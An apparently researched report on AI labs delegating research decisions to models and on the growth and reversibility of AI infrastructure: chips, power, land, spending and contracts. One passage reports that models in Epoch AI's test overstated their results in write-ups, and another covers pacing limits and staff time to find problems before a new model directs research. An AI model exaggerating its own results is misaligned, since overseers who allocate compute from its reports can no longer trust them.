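The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model of December 2025 would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best experts, and models would have matched those experts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

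If the advantage in *TasteVal* held across all of a laboratory's experiments, a model choosing how to use 100 megawatts of computing would produce as much research as people directing 230 megawatts. At the Stargate campus's cost of about $27 billion per gigawatt, the extra 130 megawatts would cost about $3.5 billion to build. The laboratory would also have to wait for construction and a power connection, whereas it could switch to letting the model choose experiments in a day.

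Competition strengthens the incentive to delegate, because a laboratory that insists on human choices would get less from the same chips than a rival that lets AI choose. People are also slow compared with 30,000 agents, and chips sit idle while someone chooses the next experiment. A manager can therefore have good reasons for handing over each decision without ever deciding that AI should run the laboratory.

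The test was small, however, with eight tasks and 24 people. The experts worked on problems set by someone else, without the background knowledge they would have had on their own projects. Using the best human attempt partly makes up for this, because it sets a higher standard than the average one.

An experiment inside Anthropic used real research sessions to test whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so the 64% probably overstates how often Claude would improve on a researcher's ordinary decisions.

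### Epoch AI's test of invention

Models have done much worse at inventing new methods than at choosing efficient experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether they could find their own way to achieve a similar improvement to Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention they had never seen. In this training technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

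Laboratories depend on occasional successes of this kind, so the result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace their best researchers, even though one invention is a narrow basis for judging models. Epoch AI also chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either.

The test and *TasteVal* are compatible, because a model can be good at finding the experiment that answers a question with the least compute and still be poor at coming up with new ideas. A laboratory with such a model would do best to let people choose the main research directions and let the model allocate compute within them.

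The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. If a laboratory relies on agents' own reports to decide which projects get more chips, a project with exaggerated results could get compute that should have gone to a better one. Researchers can rerun the experiments to check, but that uses some of the compute they hoped to save.

### Anthropic delays a training run

People still make some of the largest decisions about compute. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is among the largest single jobs a laboratory's chips perform. In this stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, before further training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

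| Activity | What Anthropic decided |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the filters against misuse improve |
| Using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Delayed by 14 days, as an experiment |
| Smaller-scale research | Continues |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend).

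The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Starting one run late doesn't necessarily delay everything else by the same amount, because researchers can keep testing ideas and use the chips for other work. The decision also doesn't bind any other laboratory.

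The 14-day wait is the part that most directly affects how much computing AI directs. It keeps Anthropic from immediately using its newest model to develop the next one, which gives staff time to find problems first. If research judgment keeps doubling every three months, a laboratory that always stayed two weeks behind would use models only about 10% less efficient than its newest ones.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting how capable models may become until developers can understand and monitor them well enough. He would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and says laboratories must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan points out that this measure does not cover the later stage of training, in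 which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on it also would not restrict delegation, since a laboratory could keep its models below the agreed level and still let them choose all of its experiments.

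## How the speeds compare

Doubling times let us compare growth rates across different resources, such as money, power and land. By *TasteVal*'s measure, AI models become twice as efficient with experimental compute every three months. Ireland's data centers would need more than seven years to double their electricity use at their 2025 growth rate.

### Doubling times

If an amount grows by a fraction g each year, after T years it is (1 + g)^T times as large. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

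T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Fitzgerald found that the four largest spenders' capital spending grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. With g = 0.84, T is 0.693 / 0.610, or 1.14 years, so their spending doubles in about 14 months.

Electricity use is growing much more slowly. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. In November 2026 it projected roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be 2.06 times as much in five years, or growth of 15.6% a year. The doubling time T is then 0.693 / 0.145, or 4.8 years.

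The same formula gives these doubling times for other cases:

| What is growing | Period | Doubling time | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power requests in Texas | November 2025 to August 2026 | 8 months | Requested |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 9 months | Committed |
| Power capacity of the largest AI site | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | In use |
| Capital spending of the four companies | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 14 months | Committed |
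| Data centers already in PJM's load | July 2024 to July 2026 | 3.3 years | In use |
| Data center floor space in Loudoun County | 2013 to 2025 | 3.9 years | In use |
| Electricity used by the world's data centers | 2025 | 4.4 years | In use |
| Electricity used by Irish data centers | 2025 | 7.3 years | In use |

Requests and spending mostly grow faster than use. The exception is the power capacity of the largest AI site at any given time, which has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The other measures marked "in use" include ordinary data centers, so their slow growth partly reflects older computing that has little to do with AI.

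A doubling time describes past growth and becomes misleading if the growth rate changes. It is especially unsuitable for a share, which cannot exceed 100%. The share of Anthropic's research in which Claude had the lead role rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and at that pace it would have passed 100% by late November.

### Why spending grows faster than electricity use

Most of the gap between 14 months and nearly five years comes from comparing AI with all data centers. If AI uses a quarter of data centers' electricity and its use grows 50% in a year while the rest grows 6%, the total grows only 17%. That matches the IEA's 2025 figure for all data centers. The 50% is the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites, whose electricity use would double in 21 months at that rate. Gartner estimates 84% growth for AI servers alone, the same as the growth in the four companies' spending.

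Electricity use also depends on every machine in service, while capital spending pays only for new ones, so even a large increase in orders changes total electricity use slowly at first. Construction adds a delay, though Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This delay cannot explain much of the difference in growth rates, because the four companies' spending was already growing by more than 60% a year in 2024 and 2025.

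Some of the extra money pays for more expensive equipment. Smith and colleagues compared successive market forecasts and found that analysts had cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts substantially, because they expected fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Memory is another cost. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

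New chips also do more computing per watt. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites rises by about 43% a year. The IEA reports even larger gains for individual tasks, whose energy use is falling at least tenfold a year. But video generation and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so these gains have not reduced total energy use.

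Power connections limit how quickly companies can use what they buy. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Building a private gas plant avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply would require on-site generating capacity 30% to 70% above the data center's demand. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects that the IEA tracked by satellite.

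Because of these limits, the IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030 rather than keep growing at the 2025 rate. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year. Growth of 50% a year would multiply their use by 7.6 over the same period.

### The stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's AI chips in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on how many calculations of a certain kind each chip can perform per second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

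The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their power needs at over 10 GW. That figure covers only the chips, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW includes the equipment around them.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier estimate, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. That period included 2023, when Epoch AI says quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after ChatGPT's release, so the change from seven months to nine is weak evidence of a slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing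 since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

When sales of computing power multiply by 2.5 each year, the chips from the latest twelve months make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 37 million H100 equivalents in January 2027. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 13% of the world total that Epoch AI had published in January. The number of chips shipped rose about 65% from the previous quarter, but their computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster.

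The estimates are uncertain because chip companies do not consistently publish sales. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips run from about a third below the central estimate to 50% above it. The count also includes delivered chips that are still waiting for a building or a power connection, so it is a better measure of how much computing power has been committed to AI than of how much is in use.

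### How much land data centers take up

Nobody tracks the total area of American data center sites. The writer Andy Masley roughly estimated that about 4,000 facilities take up 300,000 acres, or 75 acres each. Loudoun County's 245 data centers take up about 40 acres each. At that size, 4,000 facilities would take up about 160,000 acres, so his figure may be too high.

Masley also projects 600,000 to 1,000,000 acres by 2030, but his assumptions imply a much lower total. He expects capacity to rise from about 40 GW to 85 GW and allows 1,500 to 3,000 acres for each new gigawatt. The extra 45 GW would need 67,500 to 135,000 acres, bringing the total to 370,000 to 435,000. Even that may be too high, because the Stargate campus in Abilene needs about 730 acres per gigawatt and Meta's planned Hyperion site about 640.

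Companies may already control much of the land they would need. *Data Center Sites Unseen* (Haubert, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy data company Enverus that owners with links to data center developers hold 136,000 buildable acres in the lower 48 states, enough for 272 GW of data centers at two megawatts per acre. Those links do not commit anyone to build. Requests in the Texas queue alone total 474 GW, so either many of them are for projects without land, or Enverus has missed a large number of sites.

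Power plants could need more land than the data centers they supply. Masley estimates that running all American data centers on solar power in 2028 would take 2,500 to 5,000 square miles, or 1.6 to 3.2 million acres. Gas plants, which Entergy is building for Hyperion, need far less.

### Shares of the whole

A resource can grow quickly and still be a small part of the total, so the table gives both the growth rate and the share of the total for the main resources. The Texas row compares requests with the most electricity the grid has ever supplied at once.

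| Resource | Share of the whole | Growth a year | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investment in AI infrastructure, early 2026 | About 0.8% of US GDP | 84%, for the four companies' spending | Committed |
| Electricity for the world's data centers, 2025 | 1.7% of world electricity | 17% | In use |
| Electricity for US data centers, 2024 | 4.7% of US electricity | 22% forecast through 2030 | In use |
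| Power requested in Texas, August 2026 | 520% of the state's record peak | 170%, based on nine months | Requested |
| Land for US data centers | About 0.016% of the lower 48 states | 4% to 8% forecast through 2030 | In use |

The GDP figure comes from Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. The world electricity share is based on the 28,600 TWh total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The land growth rates are based on Masley's assumptions rather than his higher total.

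The world's total electricity use grew 3% in 2025, or about 830 TWh. Data centers accounted for about 70 TWh of that growth, or 8%. In the United States, Smith and colleagues expect data centers to account for a third of all growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030. In 2030 they would use 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

National shares can hide intense local pressure. Data centers use 23% of Ireland's metered electricity, for example, and would use a much larger share of Louisiana's if Meta completes Hyperion. Data centers will probably never use much of America's land, but suitable sites are close to power lines and often to people, so zoning disputes can still stop a project.

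### China and the Gulf states

In the United States, companies choose sites and then ask utilities and local governments for permission. China's government has more say in where data centers go. In 2022 it approved a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing," which directs them toward eight national hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap land and plentiful electricity.

China also expands its electricity supply much faster. It added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Solar panels and wind turbines produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas plants, so the difference in energy is smaller than the difference in capacity. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow 5.5% in China in 2026 and close to 2% in the United States. China uses roughly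 10,000 TWh a year, so its demand would grow by about 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025.

Yet China has far fewer AI chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These records can miss smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can also rent computing abroad. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, in the Inner Mongolia hub, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls limit which advanced chips China can buy, and Chinese manufacturers have not made up the shortfall. China can therefore power more AI chips than it has, while American companies have chips they cannot yet power.

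Both countries rely heavily on fossil fuels for this growth. The IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centers in the United States by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centers in China (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). It expects renewables to supply around 70% in the European Union. If electricity use roughly doubles while emissions rise 70%, emissions per unit of electricity will fall by nearly a fifth.

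In the Gulf states, governments control much of the money, land and energy, so a few agreements can commit several gigawatts. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the same computing capacity Meta now plans for Hyperion. OpenAI and its partners would build the first 1 GW, starting with 200 MW in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, aimed for 1.9 GW by 2030.

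These were plans, and the Gulf has far fewer chips in use than it aims to have. Its governments can approve campuses quickly, but chip shortages and war could still disrupt them. According to Epoch AI's figures, countries outside the United States and China have received only about 18% of AI computing power since 2022, and the Gulf shares that with Europe and the rest of Asia. War in the Middle East has also made the region riskier. The IEA reports attacks on data centers in conflict zones and says the related energy crisis could affect where companies build.

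### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Several earlier technologies also drew large investments within a few years. Spending on British railway building reached about 6% to 7% of national income in 1847, at the height of a speculative boom. American electric utilities spent roughly 1% of GDP a year on construction in the late 1920s, and telecoms companies spent slightly more than 1% in 2000. These shares are approximate and cover different kinds of spending.

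AI's share of GDP also depends on what is counted. Juniewicz puts AI-related construction, computers and networking at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% between 2015 and 2022. A Financial Times analysis, reported in Techmeme's *the AI investment boom represents ~1% of US GDP*, puts the AI boom at about 1% of GDP, which is half the share of the dot-com boom of the 1990s and similar to that of the shale oil and gas boom of the mid-2010s.

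By these figures, AI investment is much smaller than the railway boom and about the size of the telecoms boom. But the railway figure comes from the peak year, and AI spending is still rising. The four companies spent 58% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first. If American AI investment rose by the same percentage, it would have reached about 1.3% of GDP, though some of the companies' money goes abroad.

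The comparison also leaves out how long the assets last. A railway line or a fiber-optic cable can remain useful for decades, even after the company that built it goes bankrupt. Most of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for only six years. The parts of its data centers last from seven to 40 years. An AI company therefore has to keep spending to maintain its capacity, and a bust would leave behind less of lasting value.

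The AI figure also leaves out the gas plants and transmission lines that utilities build for data centers. Epoch AI counts above-normal spending on computers, data center construction and networking equipment. The electrification figure similarly omits the wiring and motors that households and factories bought. The United States imports much of its AI hardware, so a dollar of AI investment adds less to American GDP than a dollar spent on local construction.

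### How earlier forecasts fared

Some early forecasts of computing's electricity use were far too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. A quarter-century later, data centers used 4.7%. The prediction also covered computers in homes and offices, but adding those would not bring the total close to half.

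In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that data centers' electricity use could grow from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011. Smith and colleagues report later estimates of only about 60 to 80 TWh around 2017. A 2015 study by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, in its central scenario, forecast that the world's data centers would use nearly 3,000 TWh in 2030, about three times the IEA's current projection.

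These forecasters correctly expected computing to grow quickly but underestimated how much more efficient it would become. Companies replaced old servers and moved work from half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centers, which kept machines busier and wasted less power on cooling. That was partly a one-time gain, since a company can close an inefficient server room only once. Electricity use by American data centers then rose to about 150 to 200 TWh by 2023.

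Forecasts made during the AI boom have been more accurate so far. In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Use in 2025 matched the IEA's expectations, and it has since raised its 2030 figure by only about 6%. One accurate year is limited evidence, because most of the expected growth is still to come.

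Forecasts for the United States differ more. The IEA's 2025 report projected about 430 TWh in 2030, while Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh in their central case, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh. The two groups used similar methods but made different assumptions about how many chips would arrive. Smith and colleagues' new estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of the range they published in December 2024, partly because companies had shipped fewer GPUs than earlier data suggested.

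Spending forecasts are even harder to reconcile. The IEA expects investment in data centers to total about $4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or about $800 billion a year, up from $565 billion in 2025, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028. On the bank's forecast, spending from 2026 to 2028 alone would exceed the IEA's five-year total, though the two may count different costs. Even the bank expects growth to slow, with spending doubling every 22 months over that period.

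AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100 equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Its growth rate of 2.25 times a year implied about 22 million after one year, but Epoch AI counted at least 15 million in January 2026. Differences in what the two groups count may explain part of the gap. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year from Epoch AI's figure, it will reach about 94 million at the end of 2027, close to the forecast.

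## What can be taken back, and how quickly

Growth forecasts assume that companies and governments will not change course. If they did, some commitments would be easier to undo than others. A developer can withdraw a request for power in a day, but if a utility builds a gas plant for a data center, its customers can be paying for the plant for 30 years. The table ranks six kinds of commitment from easiest to hardest to undo.

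| Commitment | Who can cancel it | What canceling costs | Time to cancel or run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power request | The developer, or the grid operator if the developer misses a requirement | In Texas, the $100,000 study fee and any engineering bills | Days |
| Zoning approval | A court, or a new county board if the owner has not yet gained a right to build | Legal fees and lost tax revenue | Months to years |
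| Power contract | The customer | Minimum payments or an exit fee | 8 to 12 years in Ohio, 15 at Hyperion |
| Chips | The buyer | Payment for chips on order, or a loss on resale | About six years after delivery |
| Building | The owner, or the tenant when the lease allows | Unpaid debt or rent | 7 to 40 years |
| Power plant and line | The utility and its regulator | Unpaid construction costs, often charged to customers | 30 years or more |

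The order is approximate because it reflects both time and money. Chips usually wear out before a long power contract ends, but a company that abandons the chips loses far more money. In the original plan for Hyperion, the GPUs would have cost about $35 billion and the three gas plants $3.2 billion.

Public bodies have the most control before construction starts, when they can still refuse a connection or a rezoning. After that, the companies that signed the contracts make most of the decisions.

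### Leaving before construction

Developers abandon many projects at little cost. Energy Storage Solutions withdrew its proposal for a $19.2 billion AI campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, in the summer of 2026, after residents objected and officials discussed a two-year moratorium. The county agreed to return the company's deposit on the land, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). The $19.2 billion was the planned cost, so the withdrawal recovered very little money already spent.

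Crusoe, which is building the Stargate campus in Abilene, paused a project in Wyoming after failing to win Google and others as customers (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). Prometheus canceled a data center near Casper, Wyoming, in October but is still pursuing one in Uinta County, where it already has several local approvals (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Prometheus cancels data center proposal near Casper*).

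Texas's final rule makes it cheaper for data centers to give up a grid connection than the state first proposed. In March 2026, its Public Utility Commission proposed a nonrefundable connection fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. The rule it adopted on September 18 dropped that fee and kept only the $100,000 charge for a study, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). The commission also extended the deadlines for starting to use power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

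Under the March proposal, a developer that withdrew would also have lost 80% of the financial security left after the utility had covered its costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. If a developer had posted $100 million and the utility had spent $40 million, the developer would have recovered $12 million of the remaining $60 million. Under the adopted rule, a developer whose project stalls gets back the whole $60 million.

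Although a company can leave cheaply, the new rule makes it harder for anyone else to reclaim capacity the company isn't using. A developer can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to tell ERCOT that the capacity is unused. The March draft allowed only six months.

Many more projects may be abandoned. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk, with Texas, Ohio and Georgia the most exposed (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is more than six times the power needed by all the AI chips sold through 2025, so most of it cannot have been built yet. Canceling it would reduce future growth but not free any electricity now in use.

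### Undoing approvals and contracts

A zoning approval becomes harder to withdraw as the owner spends money on the project. Under American law, an owner who has relied on a valid approval can gain a "vested right" to finish building even if the rules change. This is one reason Loudoun County treated 23 unbuilt data centers differently from new applicants. Courts can still cancel approvals that officials gave unlawfully, as they did for the Digital Gateway and for Google's site in Botetourt County.

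Power contracts bind companies for longer. Alphabet has energy agreements that last from two to 26 years, with obligations through 2054. Most require it to pay for a minimum amount of energy, and it would owe substantial fees if it ended them early. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) includes exit fees among the protections it covers. These fees make leaving more expensive for the company and reduce what its departure costs the remaining customers.

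Alphabet's other commitments are much larger. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started, according to Fitzgerald. The total of about $1.08 trillion equals roughly nine quarters of its revenue. Alphabet expects to fulfill most of its supply agreements by the end of 2030, so a decision to stop buying chips might take years to have its full effect unless suppliers agreed to cancel orders.

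A supplier might agree to cancel an order if it had other buyers. During a shortage, Alphabet could probably pass its orders on to a rival at little cost, but the world would still have the same number of chips. In a downturn, when many companies wanted to cancel at once, suppliers would have more reason to hold them to their contracts.

Buildings are harder to give up because they can't be moved. If Alphabet stopped using its leased buildings, it would still owe rent, for up to 26 years on some leases. Meta's leases at Hyperion are short, but they come with a guarantee to investors.

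### If companies stopped buying chips

Even if every supplier let its customers cancel their orders, the chips already delivered would remain. About 65% of Alphabet's technical spending goes to servers and networking equipment, which have an expected life of six years.

Suppose a company retires every server after exactly six years, and its server purchases have grown 84% a year, as the four largest companies' capital spending did in the year to September 2026. If it bought $100 worth in the latest year, it bought $54 worth the year before and $30, $16, $9 and $5 worth in the four years before that, so the whole fleet cost about $213.

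If purchases stop today, the three oldest groups will retire over the next three years. They cost only $30 in total, so 86% of the fleet will still be running. After five years only the newest group will be left, but it makes up 47% of the original fleet. More generally, if purchases have multiplied by g each year, the share left after t years is:

(1 − g^−(6 − t)) / (1 − g^−6)

The next table compares this company with one that has bought the same amount every year. The last column measures the fleet in computing power, using Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of chips sold has grown by a factor of 2.5 each year.

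| Years after the halt | Constant purchases | Spending up 84% a year | Computing power up 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 86% | 94% |
| 4 | 33% | 72% | 84% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the hardware in a fast-growing fleet is new, so after purchases stop, the fleet shrinks slowly at first and then very quickly. If the company stopped buying hardware, it would take four years to lose a fifth of its computing power.

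The calculation measures computing by spending, which is a poor measure because a dollar buys more computing in 2026 than it did in 2021. It also assumes that spending grew 84% every year, which it did not. If spending had grown 65% a year, close to the rate in 2024 and 2025, 82% of the fleet would remain after three years and 41% after five.

Six years is also an accounting life, the period over which a company deducts a server's cost, and the server can keep working after that. Companies often replace working machines because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If nobody could buy newer machines, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones. Some would run for longer than six years, but others would fail sooner and could not be replaced.

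Computing capacity could keep growing for a while after companies stopped buying hardware. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet in service, equal to half the original cost of the technical infrastructure it was already using. Some of those assets may be offices or unfinished buildings, but any servers among them could still go into service after a halt. After companies retired their last servers, the buildings and power connections would remain, and companies could install new chips there if the halt ended.

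### What counts as reversal

Reversing society's commitments to AI can mean at least four things: stopping their growth, switching machines off, moving the resources to another use, or ending dependence on what AI does. These take very different amounts of time.

Officials can **stop growth** with an ordinary vote or rule, as many American local governments did in 2026. But a limit on new projects can leave existing ones free to expand, as Ireland's did. An AI lab can also slow one activity while continuing others, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run.

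**Switching machines off.** Disconnecting data centers from the grid takes seconds. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused 60 of them to disconnect at once. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts of excess power, and operators had to act quickly to prevent wider outages. A planned shutdown would therefore need to happen in stages. China took about four weeks to issue orders against crypto mining in its four main mining provinces, though many miners later reappeared.

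According to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), ERCOT can make large users cut their demand or switch to backup generators only after it has exhausted nearly all the reserves available in its market. It can do this only at sites whose generators can supply at least half of their demand. In July 2026, the state required an AI data center beside a wind farm to cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*.

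These powers exist to protect the grid, and a data center that switches to its own generators can keep running the same AI models. To stop the computing itself, a government would also need authority over the machines or their owners.

Electricity is the easiest resource to move to another use, and specialized equipment is the hardest. A factory could use a data center's power connection, and a utility can sell a gas plant's output to other customers. AI chips can run scientific simulations, but there may not be enough of that work for millions of them.

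So far, more resources have moved toward AI than away from it. Some Bitcoin mines, for example, are switching to AI. Those sites could later switch away from AI if another industry offered more for them, but most of the money spent on AI chips and cooling would then be lost.

A hospital or bank that relies on an AI system needs a replacement before turning it off. It may have to hire people, retrain its staff or return to software it no longer maintains. Within a day, Anthropic could stop using Claude to write its code, but its engineers could not immediately write as much themselves.

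There is little evidence on how long such a change would take across an economy, because no country has tried it. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is a poor guide, since few Chinese businesses depended on mining. The time needed probably depends less on how long chips last than on whether organizations keep people who can do the work without AI.

### Why undoing it gets more expensive

Economists call a decision locked in when undoing it costs so much that nobody is likely to try. A data center can become locked in gradually, as other people make plans that depend on it.

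Customers pay for a utility's power plants over time. If a plant closes before they have finished paying for it, the unpaid part is called a stranded cost, and customers may still have to pay it. In Wisconsin, We Energies retired its Pleasant Prairie coal plant early and in 2020 converted $100 million of the plant's stranded cost into debt that customers repay through a separate charge on their bills, according to Bates White's *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026).

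The stranded cost of a single plant falls each year as customers pay for it, but the total rises when a utility keeps adding plants. At Hyperion, regulators have approved three plants originally priced at $3.2 billion. If the seven others that Entergy wants cost the same per megawatt, all ten would cost about $10.6 billion. Regulators who approved all ten would have a much stronger reason to want Meta to stay, because their job includes protecting the customers who might have to pay if Meta left.

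Local governments come to rely on tax revenue from data centers. Loudoun County now expects them to provide 40% of its revenue, so doing without them would be far harder than it would have been in 2018. Even so, the county has paused new applications.

**Lobbying.** A larger industry has more money to spend on influencing rules and more allies who benefit from the industry, such as builders, landowners and utilities. The costs are often spread over millions of people, few of whom will follow a technical hearing to save $10 a month. In Ireland, for example, the electricity industry told regulators how important data centers were to industrial policy. In Louisiana, an executive at the utility Entergy edited regulators' motions on projects that would bring the company business.

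The softer Texas rule is weaker evidence of lobbying. Dropping a $50,000-per-megawatt fee would have benefited developers, but the commission had its own reasons to drop it. Its 2025 slides list supporting business development as an aim, alongside limiting the cost of unused infrastructure. A high fee could have driven away serious customers as well as speculators.

Lobbying also has limits. Voters favored tighter control in nearly all the local ballot measures of November 2026, despite the industry's wealth. Companies probably have more influence over rules that attract little public attention than over a data center that people can see and hear.

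A county that refuses a data center gives up tax revenue that a neighboring county may collect instead, so each county is reluctant to act alone. The same argument applies to countries. *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, contends that restricting data centers through electricity shortages would help other countries and encourage American companies to build abroad.

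China's mining ban partly supports this view, since mining recovered in other countries. But the United States has most of the AI chips and controls exports of the best ones, so it has much more influence over AI computing than China had over mining machines once they left the country. AI campuses also need large supplies of power, which few countries have ready. An American limit would probably send some projects abroad but delay or prevent others.

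Rivalry makes limits harder to impose as more places build. A country that imposed a limit early would give up a possible future industry. If it waited, it could lose jobs, tax revenue and services it already had. An agreement between several countries would reduce that risk, but each would need to trust that the others were keeping to it.

### What private owners do in a bust

The main argument against lock-in is that companies own most of these resources and stop spending when they expect to lose money, without needing a vote or a new law. Microsoft pulled out of an AI data center project in Britain in October 2026 because of electricity delays, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). Local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even well-known projects backed by large technology companies, according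 to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

The telecoms bust shows how quickly an industry can cut its investment. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Prices then collapsed as too many networks competed for customers. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and two of the largest network builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

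Investors withdrew their money from fiber much faster than most public bodies could have, and no government had to decide that the country was putting too much into it. AI spending could fall the same way unless today's investors have some reason to be more patient. The four largest AI spenders have stronger businesses than most telecoms builders had, but in the third quarter of 2026 three of them were already spending more cash than they generated.

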